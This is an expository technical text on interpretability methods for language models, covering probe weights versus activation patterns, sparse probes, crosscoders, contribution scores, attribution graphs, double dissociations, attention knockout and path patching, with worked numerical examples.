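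Probes on language models have the same problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares weights and patterns for 150 of its probes. They pointed in very different directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the average activations of the two classes, with a median similarity of 0.99. The pattern also changed less with the training data. Among five versions of each probe, trained on overlapping sets of questions, the two least similar weight vectors had a median similarity of 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the two least similar patterns.

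For a two-class property, then, subtracting one class average from the other gives nearly the same map with much less effort. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) places this difference and the best linear classifier at opposite ends of one family of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is now the covariance within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the covariance affects the direction. With λ near zero, the formula cancels correlated noise as fully as it can. As λ grows, the direction turns towards Δμ. A researcher who changes λ could therefore report a different number of important coordinates from the same activations. The formula describes this family of directions exactly, but probes trained by an optimiser can learn directions outside it, particularly when there are fewer examples than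 coordinates.

Probes trained without a penalty on their weights are especially risky. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines why least-squares probes select directions that prove misleading when researchers intervene on them. It describes the activations by their principal directions, which are uncorrelated. A least-squares probe gives each direction a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. A direction with variance 0.01 and covariance 0.05 gets a weight of 5, while one with variance 4 and covariance 2 gets 0.5, so the probe puts ten times more weight on the first direction even though the network's activations hardly vary along it.

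The pattern is not always the right thing to inspect. It includes everything that varies with the probe's output, so if toxic texts contain more swearing, the units for swearing will appear in the toxicity pattern. A poor probe also produces a poor pattern, because leftover noise in its output makes the noisy channels look relevant. Finally, the pattern shows where the signal appears in the data, but later components of the network may depend on other units. A component that reads the property may receive the same disturbance as the probe and need channel 2 to cancel d, in which case ablating channel 2 would harm the model even though that channel doesn't carry the signal.

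### What a sparse probe shows

Another way to count units is to restrict the probe to a few of them. Wang, Qiu and colleagues did this for grammaticality in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), using six open models with roughly one to nine billion parameters. They took sentences from newspaper articles and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They trained probes on last-token activations to tell the originals from the damaged copies.

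The probes also worked on natural errors. BLiMP, a standard test, contains pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". A probe with access to one full layer scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model.

For the sparse version, Wang and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one long vector and trained a probe with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Such a penalty, known as the lasso, drives most weights to exactly zero. They adjusted it until between 0.01% and 0.5% of the weights remained, then trained a new probe on the surviving coordinates alone. At 0.01%, about ten coordinates were left, and the probe still worked well. (The paper calls them neurons, but they are coordinates of the hidden state, not neurons inside an MLP.)

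The researchers also trained probes on 30 random sets of coordinates for each size, and these did well too. The success of the probes trained on selected coordinates is therefore weaker evidence for a local code than it first appears. The selected coordinates still did better than the random ones, and their advantage grew as the sets got smaller.

The random sets change the conclusion because they show that a small set can succeed even when other sets of the same size do just as well. For example, suppose grammaticality is spread evenly, so that the two classes differ by half a standard deviation on every coordinate. One coordinate alone then gives an AUROC of only 0.64. If the noise on different coordinates is independent, any ten together separate the classes by 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.6 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. Ten coordinates would therefore suffice even though the code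 is as distributed as possible.

The random sets also succeeded, which means that much of the information is available almost anywhere. If they had stayed at chance while the selected sets succeeded, the information would have been concentrated. The selected sets' accuracy is evidence of concentration only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of the random sets.

The lasso can also make a distributed property look localised. When many coordinates carry nearly the same information, it tends to keep a few and set the others to zero, even though the others are almost as good. Haufe and colleagues point out more generally that sparse weights can extract a signal that is present in many channels, and that weights spread over many channels can extract a signal that is present in only one.

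Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is distributed across most layers, that a small subset carries a disproportionate share, and that grammaticality might be localised to a handful of neurons. The results from random sets support the first claim well. The gap between the selected and random sets supports the second, but only weakly supports the third, because the best ten of many thousands of coordinates will beat an average ten in almost any code. A researcher could test the third claim by deleting the selected coordinates and training a new probe on the rest. If the new probe does about as well, the selected coordinates held no unique information. Repeating the selection after a random rotation would show whether the original coordinates matter.

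### Separating copies from a shared code

Ablating single units can also give a misleading count. If removing any one unit has no effect, the others may be copies of it, or each may hold only a small part of a distributed code. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) introduces a way to tell these cases apart.

The experiment uses a purpose-built transformer with 125 million parameters and 12 layers. Half of the design's basic MLP operations are intersections, which multiply two values between 0 and 1, roughly like "A and B". Extra terms in the training objective push these values towards 0 or 1 to make each unit easier to interpret. Zeroing the output of any one intersection unit had almost no effect on the model's predictions, but zeroing all of them across the network raised the loss by 0.65 nats.

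For the rank test, Oskin replaced everything that a layer's intersection units add to the residual stream with a simplified version, in which the contribution at every token had to be a mixture of the same r directions. The test is to raise r, the rank of this version, until the model's performance returns.

If 180 units always have the same activity f and write along the directions v₁ to v₁₈₀, their total output is

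f·v₁ + f·v₂ + … + f·v₁₈₀ = f·(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₈₀)

which always lies along one direction, so r = 1 is enough. If many units are active at different times and write in different directions, r has to be much larger. Unlike the participation ratio, the rank doesn't change when the residual stream is rotated.

In the first layer, four directions restored 95% of the effect. Each operation had about 180 units, and for each one Oskin found a single unit whose activity correlated with it above 0.9. In layers 9 and 10, full recovery required about 256 directions in a stream with 768 coordinates. Each operation there drew on 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit had a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.7 with the whole operation. Early layers thus contained many copies of a few operations, while late layers spread each operation across units that did not represent it individually.

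The comparison with single units is essential, because low rank alone doesn't prove that units are copies. Suppose twenty neurons each detect a different sign of dissatisfaction in a hotel review and all write along the same direction. One direction would restore their entire effect, yet none of the neurons could replace the rest. Their outputs have rank one because they write to the same place, although they compute different things. (A later section uses joint ablation to separate backup copies from shared work more directly.)

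Choosing directions by how much the activity varies along them would have been misleading. At every layer, one pattern accounted for 74% to 90% of the variance in the units' activity. In layer 10, restoring one direction recovered only 3.7% of the lost performance. The model's performance depended mostly on many weaker directions.

The result also depended on the type of property. In layer 10, Oskin compared the best single intersection unit with the best linear combination of all of them. For detecting newlines, the single unit had an AUROC of 1.00 and the combination had 0.97. A combination has more weights to fit, so it can do slightly worse on new text. For capitalised words, the single unit had 0.75 and the combination had 0.82. An operation that responded to clause and sentence boundaries was spread over 21 units, and no single unit reproduced it.

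These results come from one training run of a small and unusual model, so ordinary transformers may not show the same change from copies to a shared code. The test itself can be run on any transformer, because it only requires recording and replacing a block's output. The training also favoured units that are easy to interpret, but some abstract properties still ended up spread over many of them, so making individual units readable evidently doesn't force each concept into one unit.

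### Features spread over several layers

The coordinates that Wang and colleagues selected came from many layers, with the highest concentration in the last. This doesn't mean that many layers compute grammaticality. Signals persist in the residual stream, so a vector that joins all the layers contains the same signal many times, and the lasso may have picked coordinates carrying that signal from different layers.

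A property can also be spread across layers in a stronger sense, where no single layer's output contains the complete feature. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 adds 0.4 along some direction, the MLP in layer 6 adds 0.6, and a head in layer 9 responds only if the total exceeds 0.8. Someone who studies each MLP separately would find two weak signals and might dismiss both.

Sparse autoencoders usually describe one layer at a time, so they split a feature that two MLPs build together and duplicate a persistent feature in every layer it passes through. A feature that lasts from layer 8 to layer 30 could appear 23 times. Matching these copies by direction is unreliable, because later components may rewrite a property along a different direction.

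Oskin's model shows how much the frame of reference can differ between layers. When he used the model's final output matrix to translate the outputs of MLP units into vocabulary, 38.7% matched a recognisable category of words. The share rose to 65.3% when he also counted units that were readable after a learned linear transformation. Many units that looked meaningless were therefore readable in different coordinates, though about a third were not readable with either method.

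Crosscoders address the repetition by describing several layers together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder approximates the activation at each layer l as

h(l) ≈ f₁d₁(l) + f₂d₂(l) + …

In a crosscoder, each feature has one activity f, shared by all layers, and a separate direction d(l) for each layer. The persistent feature therefore counts once instead of 23 times, even if its direction changes between layers. A crosscoder trained on MLP outputs can likewise combine the contributions of layers 5 and 6 into one feature.

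The length of d(l) shows how strongly the feature appears at each layer, but not where the network computed it, because a standard crosscoder estimates f from all the layers at once. Its estimate for layer 8 may rely on evidence that arises only in layer 20. The result also depends on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty, as with an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write the weights as a sum of parts, each of which may include weights from any layer. They train the parts so that their sum matches the original weights, each part is simple, and only a few are needed for any one input. If layers 5 and 6 together implement one mechanism, the method can in principle return it as one part. It recovered known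 mechanisms in toy networks, including some spread across layers, but it was difficult to scale.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, makes the approach more scalable by splitting each weight matrix into very simple pieces and learning which ones matter for each input. But each piece belongs to a single matrix, so researchers still have to work out which pieces from different layers form one mechanism.

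## Tracing a probe reading to the components that produced it

How a layer codes a property doesn't show which components put it there. For a linear probe on the residual stream, researchers can start by splitting the score exactly into one number per component. Counting the contributors is harder, because some raise the score while others lower it. Finding where the signal originated is harder still, because a component that adds a lot to the score may have got its information from elsewhere.

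### Splitting the score

As before, a component with output c contributes w·c to the score. Here the embedding also counts as a component, c₀. The contributions include only what components write at the probe's token position, up to the probe's layer, so a probe after layer 12 excludes everything from layer 13 onward.

Separating the contributions of attention heads takes an extra step, because a typical transformer joins the results of all the heads in a layer into one vector and multiplies it by a single matrix. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) follows Elhage and colleagues in splitting this matrix into one block per head. Multiplying each head's result by its block gives that head's output, and these outputs add up to the attention layer's output. An MLP's output is likewise a sum over its neurons, so a researcher can also compute a contribution for each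 neuron.

A probe on the raw residual stream needs no correction for normalisation. Each component normalises its own input, but c is what it adds afterwards, so c already includes the effect. Some probes, however, read the stream after normalisation. A common version, RMSNorm, divides h by the root mean square r of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. If g is the list of these constants and g∘c means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, the score becomes

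s = w·(g∘c₀)/r + w·(g∘c₁)/r + … + w·(g∘cₙ)/r + b

The researcher holds r fixed at its value from the run in question, as Chang and colleagues do when they split a model's output. LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and the researcher can do this subtraction separately for each component.

This split is exact for one run, but r depends on every component. Suppose one component writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), the probe's weights are (1, 0), and every constant in g is 1. The root mean square of (3, 4) is 3.54, so the score is 3/3.54 = 0.85, and the second component contributes 0. Yet removing that component raises the score to 1.41, because r falls to 2.12. The scale also varies between tokens. According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), this changes the size of heads' contributions but not their ranking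 at any one token, so a contribution of 2 at one token may not be comparable to a contribution of 2 at another.

Contributions also need a point of comparison. Chang and colleagues treated each component's direct contribution to the output as a separate prediction and tested these predictions on eight classification tasks. In four models, between 23% and 30% of components gave the same label to every test example. If such a component added 2 to the toxicity score of every text, it would help explain why a text scores 6 instead of 4, but not why toxic texts score higher than harmless ones.

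Subtracting each component's average contribution over a reference set removes such constants. The remaining contributions add up to the difference between this score and the average score over that set. The result therefore depends on the reference set. For a toxic text, using harmless texts on the same topic removes much of the topic's contribution to the score, while using random web pages leaves most of it in.

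### Counting the contributors

Suppose four components contribute 2.0, 1.5, −1.0 and 0.5, and b is zero, so the score is 3.0. Dividing by the total gives shares of 67%, 50%, −33% and 17%. These add up to 100%, but the two largest account for 117% of the score. If the third component contributed −3.4 instead, the total would be 0.6 and the shares would be 333%, 250%, −567% and 83%, even though the other three contributions are unchanged.

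The effective number of contributors avoids dividing by the total:

N = (|x₁| + |x₂| + …)² / (x₁² + x₂² + …)

Each x is one component's contribution. The formula has the same form as the participation ratio, and N equals k when k components make contributions of equal size, whatever their signs. In the example, N = 5.0²/7.5 = 3.3. Replacing −1.0 with −3.4 gives N = 7.4²/18.06 = 3.0, so N barely changes, while the percentages become useless.

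N is calculated from absolute contributions, so it counts components that cancel each other. Suppose one head contributes 3.0 and 2,000 neurons contribute 0.01 each, half of them positive and half negative. The neurons cancel out, so the total of 3.0 comes from the head alone. But the absolute contributions add up to 23, which gives an effective number of about 58. Covering 90% of the absolute contributions would take the head and 1,770 neurons. A researcher could therefore report 1, 58 or 1,771 contributors from the same data. Reporting the positive and negative totals alongside N shows the cancellation.

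Real models can show a gap this large. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) applied the same arithmetic to the output of 18 models, replacing w with the direction for the predicted token and counting each MLP neuron and each attention-head channel as a component. Measured by absolute contributions, one prediction rested on 3,000 to 200,000 components, depending on the model. Measuring against the net total instead reduced the count to dozens. The contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times that net total.

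In the 12-layer model that Oskin studied most closely, 53 components supplied 90% of the net total, but eight were enough to produce the prediction. He set every other component to zero at the position where the model makes its prediction and let the eight recompute their outputs, and the model still chose the same token. Keeping eight random components instead never preserved the model's choice in 115 predictions.

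This intervention is good evidence that the small count doesn't just result from how contributions were counted. But it left the earlier positions intact, so the eight components could still use everything the full model had computed there. The results also concern output tokens, and the amount of cancellation may differ for a probe direction in a middle layer.

The largest contributor isn't necessarily the most informative component. In Llama-2-7B, Chang and colleagues found that the best single component for each task was right 66.6% of the time on average, compared with 61.2% for the whole model. They chose these components using the test data, so 66.6% is an upper limit. Still, one component can hold most of the information about a property while many less informative ones determine the total.

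### The last writer and the origin

A large contribution identifies a component that wrote the signal into the residual stream where the probe reads it, which may not be the component that computed it. Suppose a head in layer 9 contributes 2.0 to a dissatisfaction score at the end of a hotel review. The head attends mostly to the word "filthy", which an MLP in layer 2 has already marked as negative. The head only copies that result, but the whole 2.0 counts as its contribution. The MLP doesn't appear in the sum because it wrote at a different token.

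A component can also go uncredited when it works at the same token as the probe. A head in layer 3 might write along a direction unrelated to w, and an MLP in layer 7 might convert that signal into the direction the probe reads. The head then gets no credit, although the MLP depends on it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* lists this among the sources of error in direct contributions, along with later heads that amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote.

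To trace a head's contribution back one step, researchers treat its attention weights as fixed. The contribution then splits over the tokens the head attends to:

w·c = a₁(v·h₁) + a₂(v·h₂) + …

Here a is the attention weight on a token, h is the normalised stream at that token, and v is the probe direction translated back through the head's matrices. The product v·h is therefore what the token would add to the probe reading if the head attended only to it. If the attention weight on "filthy" is 0.8 and v·h there is 2.4, that word supplies 1.92 of the head's contribution of 2.0. The stream at "filthy" is again a sum over components. If the layer-2 MLP provides 1.9 of the 2.4, then 0.8 × 1.9 ≈ 1.5 of the head's contribution comes from that MLP.

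This explains what the head copied, but not why it attended to "filthy". Chen and colleagues therefore trace three routes back from each head. The value route leads to the content the head copied. The other two lead to the query at the current token and the key at the earlier one, whose match sets the attention weight. For an MLP, they divide the credit among its neurons, then among the components that fed each neuron. They repeat this until all the credit reaches the embeddings. They weight the three routes equally by convention rather than on the basis of a measurement.

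Each step divides by the total contribution, which can be close to zero when positive and negative contributions cancel, so credit can be inflated at every step. Chen and colleagues limit this by never dividing by less than 80% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values. For contributions of 2.0, 1.5, −1.0 and 0.5, they divide by 4.0 instead of 3.0, which gives shares of 50%, 37.5%, −25% and 12.5%. This method keeps every share at or below 125%, but the shares in this example add up to only 75%, so a quarter of the credit is lost at this step.

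Chen and colleagues tested the method on a known mechanism in GPT-2 small. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model predicts "Alice". Earlier patching experiments had found one group of heads that copies a name to the output, and a second group that steers the first away from the repeated name by changing its queries. When they traced credit back from the copying heads, the steering heads typically ranked first on the query route and tenth on the key route, which matches the patching results.

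These rankings excluded first-layer heads, which received high credit on every prompt and would have made some ranks worse. On comparison prompts without a repeated name, components from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while other strong contributors appeared at most 19 points less often.

### Heads and source tokens in relational recall

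Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, built the split by head into the probe. They had four models, with one to eight billion parameters, fill in two blanked-out names in each sentence. Just before the model wrote the second name, a probe classified the relation between the two. In a sentence about Jackie Shroff and his son Tiger Shroff, for example, the relation is "child".

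The probe received the separate outputs of the attention heads, reduced to the 3,000 most informative numbers per relation. With five relations and five training examples of each, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 75% to 87% for a probe on the combined attention activation. With only one example of each relation, the probe on the separate outputs did worse, at 38% to 43% compared with 59% to 66%.

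A probe on the residual stream receives only the sum of the components' outputs, so it has to apply the same weights to all of them. Popovič and Färber's probe can weight each head differently and ignore noisy ones. Later components also receive only the sum, so this probe's higher accuracy doesn't show that they could read the relation equally well.

To explain a prediction, Popovič and Färber subtract a weighted average of the other relations' weights from the weights of the predicted relation, with likelier alternatives counting for more. Each difference Δw, multiplied by the corresponding input x, gives the evidence for the predicted relation over its rivals. Adding this up over all the inputs from one head gives that head's score:

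HeadScore = Δw₁x₁ + Δw₂x₂ + …

TokenScore divides the same evidence by source token, using the fact that a head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to.

In a harder test with 16 relations, performance varied widely. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". Popovič and Färber then counted how many heads it took to reach 95% of the absolute HeadScores. The probes were more precise for relations that needed fewer heads.

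This is a correlation across 16 relations, and precision was also higher for relations with fewer possible answers and more similar wording, so concentrated evidence may just be a sign of an easy relation. If many heads cancel each other, counting by absolute values also makes a relation look distributed, as in Oskin's larger counts.

TokenScore can help check whether a probe relies on shortcuts. For the relation "crosses", it was high for the word "crosses", which expresses the relation, but also for "bridge", which merely tends to occur with it. Across the four models, words typical of the predicted relation received almost half of the positive TokenScore, but a token's score correlated only weakly with its typicality (about 0.1). Only 5% to 8% of the probe's errors met the researchers' criteria for reliance on typical words, which doesn't show how often such words led to correct answers.

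The signal behind a high TokenScore for "bridge" may come from other words, because by the middle layers, earlier attention heads have brought information from them into the residual stream at that position. More generally, Popovič and Färber point out that their scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation.

### Building a graph back from the probe score

Palit and colleagues trace a probe score back through the MLPs as well, with a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution. They replace each MLP with a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input using only a few active features:

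MLP(h) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation, whereas a transcoder approximates an MLP's output from its input. Palit and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A signal that persists across layers can therefore count as one feature, as it can in a crosscoder.

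For a given prompt, one method fixes the attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP nonlinearities at their values from the run. This makes the remaining paths between features linear, so the method can calculate how much each feature's output raises or lowers a later feature or the probe score. It works backwards from the score to build a graph of these influences, then keeps the features that together explain 80% of the effect and the connections that explain 95% of what remains.

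The same procedure can start from the next token's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities). Palit and colleagues built both graphs for each prompt and sorted the features into those found only in the probe's graph, those found only in the token's graph, and those found in both. They then ablated each group on 50 prompts per property. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

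| Property | Original score | Score without probe-only features | Tokens changed | Score without shared features | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 36.5 | 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 0.6 | 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −11.2 | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing the token-only features changed the next token in 92% to 100% of cases but moved the average score by at most 0.7. The probe-only features accounted for 61 of the 102 points for toxicity, but only 12 of the 42 for truthfulness.

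The results for Llama-3.2-1B were weaker. Removing the probe-only features lowered the toxicity score from 0.43 to −0.10 and changed no tokens, as in Gemma. The truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, its graph had about 11 probe-only features, and removing them left the score at 0.11. The sentiment score rose from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in magnitude, but the score changed sign and ended about five times as far from zero.

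They suggest that truthfulness is more distributed than toxicity and shares more machinery with text generation. The ablations support the second claim, because removing the shared features cut the truthfulness score by 93%. The ablations don't establish the first claim, and the average graphs are almost the same size, with about 356 probe-only and shared features combined for toxicity and about 358 for truthfulness.

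How often individual features recur is better evidence of a difference between toxicity and truthfulness. Two first-layer features, one for insults about mental capacity and one for swear words and slurs, each appeared in about half of the toxicity prompts and were associated with large changes in the score. The most informative truthfulness features were each active in fewer prompts, mostly 14 to 21 of 100. The truthfulness score thus seems to depend on different features for different statements, but each individual score could still come mainly from a few features. Computing N for each prompt would test this.

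The toxicity features also illustrate how the last component to write a signal can differ from the one where it originated. The toxicity score rises most steeply at layer 22, but features in the first layer already predict much of it. The features also give reason to doubt the probe, which may be relying on rude words. Palit and colleagues trained it on pairs of toxic and detoxified sentences about the same topic so that it couldn't rely on topical keywords, but detoxifying a sentence often removes its rude words.

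Palit and colleagues also found that the shape of a layer's graph predicts the probe's accuracy at that layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91 in Gemma. More accurate layers had influence concentrated in fewer features, which resembles Popovič and Färber's finding about heads. In Llama, the evidence was much weaker once they compared layers within the same property. The comparison is also mismatched, because the graphs explain the difference between the class averages, while the accuracies come from a direction corrected for correlations between coordinates.

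### Does a double dissociation show separate circuits?

Palit and colleagues call the ablation results a double dissociation and conclude that representing a property and producing text use separable circuits. The term comes from neuropsychology. If one patient can no longer read irregular words but can still read made-up ones, and another patient shows the reverse, this suggests that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

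Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, obtained this pattern from a network that had no separate modules for the two kinds of item. The network mapped written words to meanings using feed-forward connections, which carry signals from input to output, and recurrent connections, which feed signals back. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the recurrent ones mainly impaired concrete words, even though both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

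Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, disputes the wider conclusion. In his simulations with Chater, damage to fully distributed networks produced only single dissociations, in which one task is affected much more than the other but never the reverse. He considers Plaut's result compatible with this and attributes the apparent conflict to terminology. That is reasonable if "module" can mean any part that some tasks depend on more than others, but such a part need not be dedicated to one task. Bullinaria also accepts that some double dissociations arise without modules, for example when two tasks use the same resource in different ways.

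Chance can also produce an apparent double dissociation. When one appears in a network with a single route, *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes it to normal variation in the network's performance. Chater concludes that double dissociations are not generally a reliable guide to structure and that researchers must judge each case with other evidence.

A further complication is that Palit and colleagues chose the features to ablate by their estimated effects. Suppose each of 100 features has a 50% chance of adding 1 to the probe score and an independent 50% chance of adding 1 to the next token's logit. About 25 features will affect only the score, 25 only the logit, 25 both and 25 neither. Removing the score-only group halves the score and leaves the logit unchanged, and removing the logit-only group does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though chance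 alone determined which features were in each group.

The ablations still confirm that features in the graphs have roughly the predicted effects. But the circuits overlap substantially. In Gemma, removing about 166 shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66 points, slightly more than removing about 190 probe-only features did. An unchanged top token may also hide a smaller effect, since an ablation could lower its probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and leave it in first place. Reporting changes in the logit would reveal this, and ablating random groups of features of the same size would show how unusual the results are.

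### What a replacement model leaves out

A graph built with transcoders describes a replacement model, which may differ from the original. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that features the transcoder misses or merges can't appear correctly in the graph. For example, *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders, without correcting for errors. The images kept their overall composition and style, but small objects, textures and sharp edges changed. A transcoder for a language model might similarly preserve the topic of a text but lose the detail that a probe detects.

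Researchers often check a replacement language model by comparing its predictions with the original's. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement and the original agreed on the most likely next token 98.7% of the time. Such agreement is weak evidence that their probe scores also match, because a probe score can change by 61 points while the next token stays the same. Two models can also compute the same answer in different ways.

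Cross-layer transcoders can misidentify where a signal is computed. Suppose an MLP in layer 2 detects an insult and an MLP in layer 10 uses that signal to compute toxicity. A layer-2 feature in the transcoder can reproduce the layer-10 MLP's output directly. The attribution graph would then place the whole process in layer 2 and omit the layer-10 step that the original model performs.

Freezing the attention weights also limits what the graph can show. It can show that a head carried a signal from "filthy" to the end of a review, but not which earlier features made the head attend to that word. Finding those features requires tracing the queries and keys, as Chen and colleagues do.

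For the MLPs, a direct check is to include the transcoder's error in the score. If ε is the difference between an MLP's real output and the transcoder's version, then

w·MLP(h) = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·constant + w·ε

The last term, w·ε, is the part of the MLP's contribution that the features fail to explain. If an MLP contributes 3.0 to the score and w·ε is 2.0, the features and the constant account for only a third of that contribution, even if the replacement model predicts the next token well.

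## Following a signal across layers and token positions

Contribution scores and attribution graphs work backwards from a probe reading. Researchers can also follow a signal forwards from the component that writes it, to find where else it appears and which components use it. In a transformer, a signal can travel up through the layers at one token or across to later tokens.

### Along depth and along the sequence

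In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes an example in which information moves across both layers and token positions. A model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". At the token "Jordan", it combines "Michael" and "Jordan" to identify the person. MLP layers at that token then retrieve facts about him, such as basketball and Chicago, before the text indicates which fact will matter. The model retrieves the relevant fact later, when it has to name the sport.

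Once an MLP adds the basketball signal to the residual stream at "Jordan", every later layer can read it at that position. An attention head then copies the signal from "Jordan" to "of", where the model predicts the next word.

A signal in the residual stream persists through later layers until another component cancels it, but its influence may fade sooner. Each component normalises the stream before processing it, so if the stream doubles in size while the signal stays the same, the signal has half the effect.

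An attention head can only read from the current and earlier tokens, and only what previous layers have written there. If a signal appears at "of" after layer 12 but not at "Jordan" until layer 15, no head can have copied it from "Jordan" to "of", unless the probe missed an earlier form of it at "Jordan". A signal can also be copied in several steps. For example, one head may copy it from "Jordan" to "sport", and a head in a later layer may copy it from "sport" to "of".

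### One signal, twenty readings

Suppose an MLP in layer 10 adds 3 along a probe's direction at the token "Jordan", and no later component writes along that direction. A researcher who applies the same probe after each of layers 10 to 29 gets twenty readings of 3. All twenty readings come from that one MLP's output, though they could be mistaken for a process spread over twenty layers.

Subtracting neighbouring readings reveals this, because the score can only change by what the new layer adds:

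s(l) − s(l−1) = w·(everything that layer l adds)

In the example, the difference is 3 at layer 10 and zero at every later layer. The method requires the same weights w at every layer, so it doesn't work with a separately trained probe for each layer. A difference of zero can also result from contributions that cancel out.

Twenty positive readings at twenty different tokens are just as ambiguous. Heads may have copied one signal to all of them, or the model may have computed it afresh at each. In neither case should a researcher treat them as twenty independent pieces of evidence. If n readings are equally noisy and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

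n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent readings. For twenty readings with a correlation of 0.9, this is 20/18.1, or about 1.1.

Twenty correlated readings may come from twenty separate computations that respond to the same word. An intervention can test whether they share a source. The researcher replaces the activation at "Jordan" with one from a sentence about Tiger Woods, runs the rest of the model, and takes the twenty readings again. If they all switch from basketball to golf, they all depend on the activation at "Jordan". Any reading that stays the same has another source, or at least a backup that is enough to produce it.

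### Attention knockout

Attention knockout tests whether information moves directly from one token to another. To test the connection from "Jordan" to "of", the researcher runs the model normally and records the probe reading or the answer. The researcher then runs it again with attention from "of" to "Jordan" blocked in chosen heads and layers, and compares the results.

The usual way to block the connection is to set the attention score for "Jordan" to minus infinity before the model converts the scores into weights. The weight on "Jordan" becomes zero, and the other weights grow so that the total is still one. If a head had weights of 0.6 on "Jordan", 0.3 on the first token and 0.1 on "plays", the new weights are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The cut doesn't change the layers below it, and the signal at "Jordan" remains available to other tokens. Later components are not held fixed, so their outputs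 can change in response to the cut.

Repeating the test on successive groups of layers shows where the transfer happens. Suppose a basketball probe at "of" normally gives 4.0 after layer 25. Blocking the connection in layers 1–8 or 9–16 leaves the reading at 4.0, but blocking it in layers 17–24 lowers it to 0.5. The direct transfer that the reading depends on therefore happens in layers 17–24.

A drop doesn't show whether the heads copied "basketball" or copied Jordan's identity, from which an MLP at "of" then retrieved the sport. A later section explains how to tell these apart. Part of the drop may also come from the extra attention the other tokens receive, so the researcher should block an equally strong connection to an unrelated token for comparison.

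If the reading survives a cut in every layer, the signal may have travelled through an intermediate token such as "sport". Blocking attention to "Jordan" from all later tokens also removes these indirect routes. If the reading survives that too, it does not need anything from the token "Jordan", although "Jordan" may still have supplied a redundant copy of the signal in the intact model.

### Path patching

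Attention knockout cuts a connection between tokens, whereas path patching tests a connection between components. Let the sender be the layer-10 MLP at "Jordan" and the receiver a head in layer 18 that acts at "of". The comparison sentence is "Tiger Woods plays the sport of", and the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the Jordan sentence and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the Woods sentence and store the MLP's output at "Woods".
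3. Go back to the Jordan sentence and insert that output at "Jordan", while holding every other component between the MLP and the head at its stored value. Record what the head would now read at "Jordan".
4. Run the Jordan sentence again, give this altered input to the head alone, and let everything after the head respond.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the altered input in step 3 is simply

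h′ = h − c + c′

where h is the stream that the head originally read at "Jordan", c is the MLP's output for Jordan, and c′ is its output for Woods.

If the answer shifts from "basketball" towards "golf", the head uses the MLP's output directly, and the answer depends on that connection. If the answer stays the same, the head may not use the MLP's output, or may use it only after another component has transformed it. The test can't detect this indirect use because step 3 freezes those other components. A backup component may also have preserved the answer.

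Ordinary activation patching replaces the MLP's output and lets all later components respond, so it measures the combined effect of every route. Suppose this shifts the balance between "basketball" and "golf" by 2.0. If patching only the path from the MLP to the one head shifts it by 1.5, that head passes on most of the effect, but if the shift is only 0.1, other components matter more. The effects of separate paths may not add up to 2.0, because later components are nonlinear.

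The researcher can also alter only one of the head's inputs. Changing the values tests whether the head copies the MLP's signal, and changing the keys tests whether the signal attracts the head's attention. In the name-completion mechanism of GPT-2 small, one group of heads affects where another group attends by changing the second group's queries, so a test that changed only the values would miss that connection.

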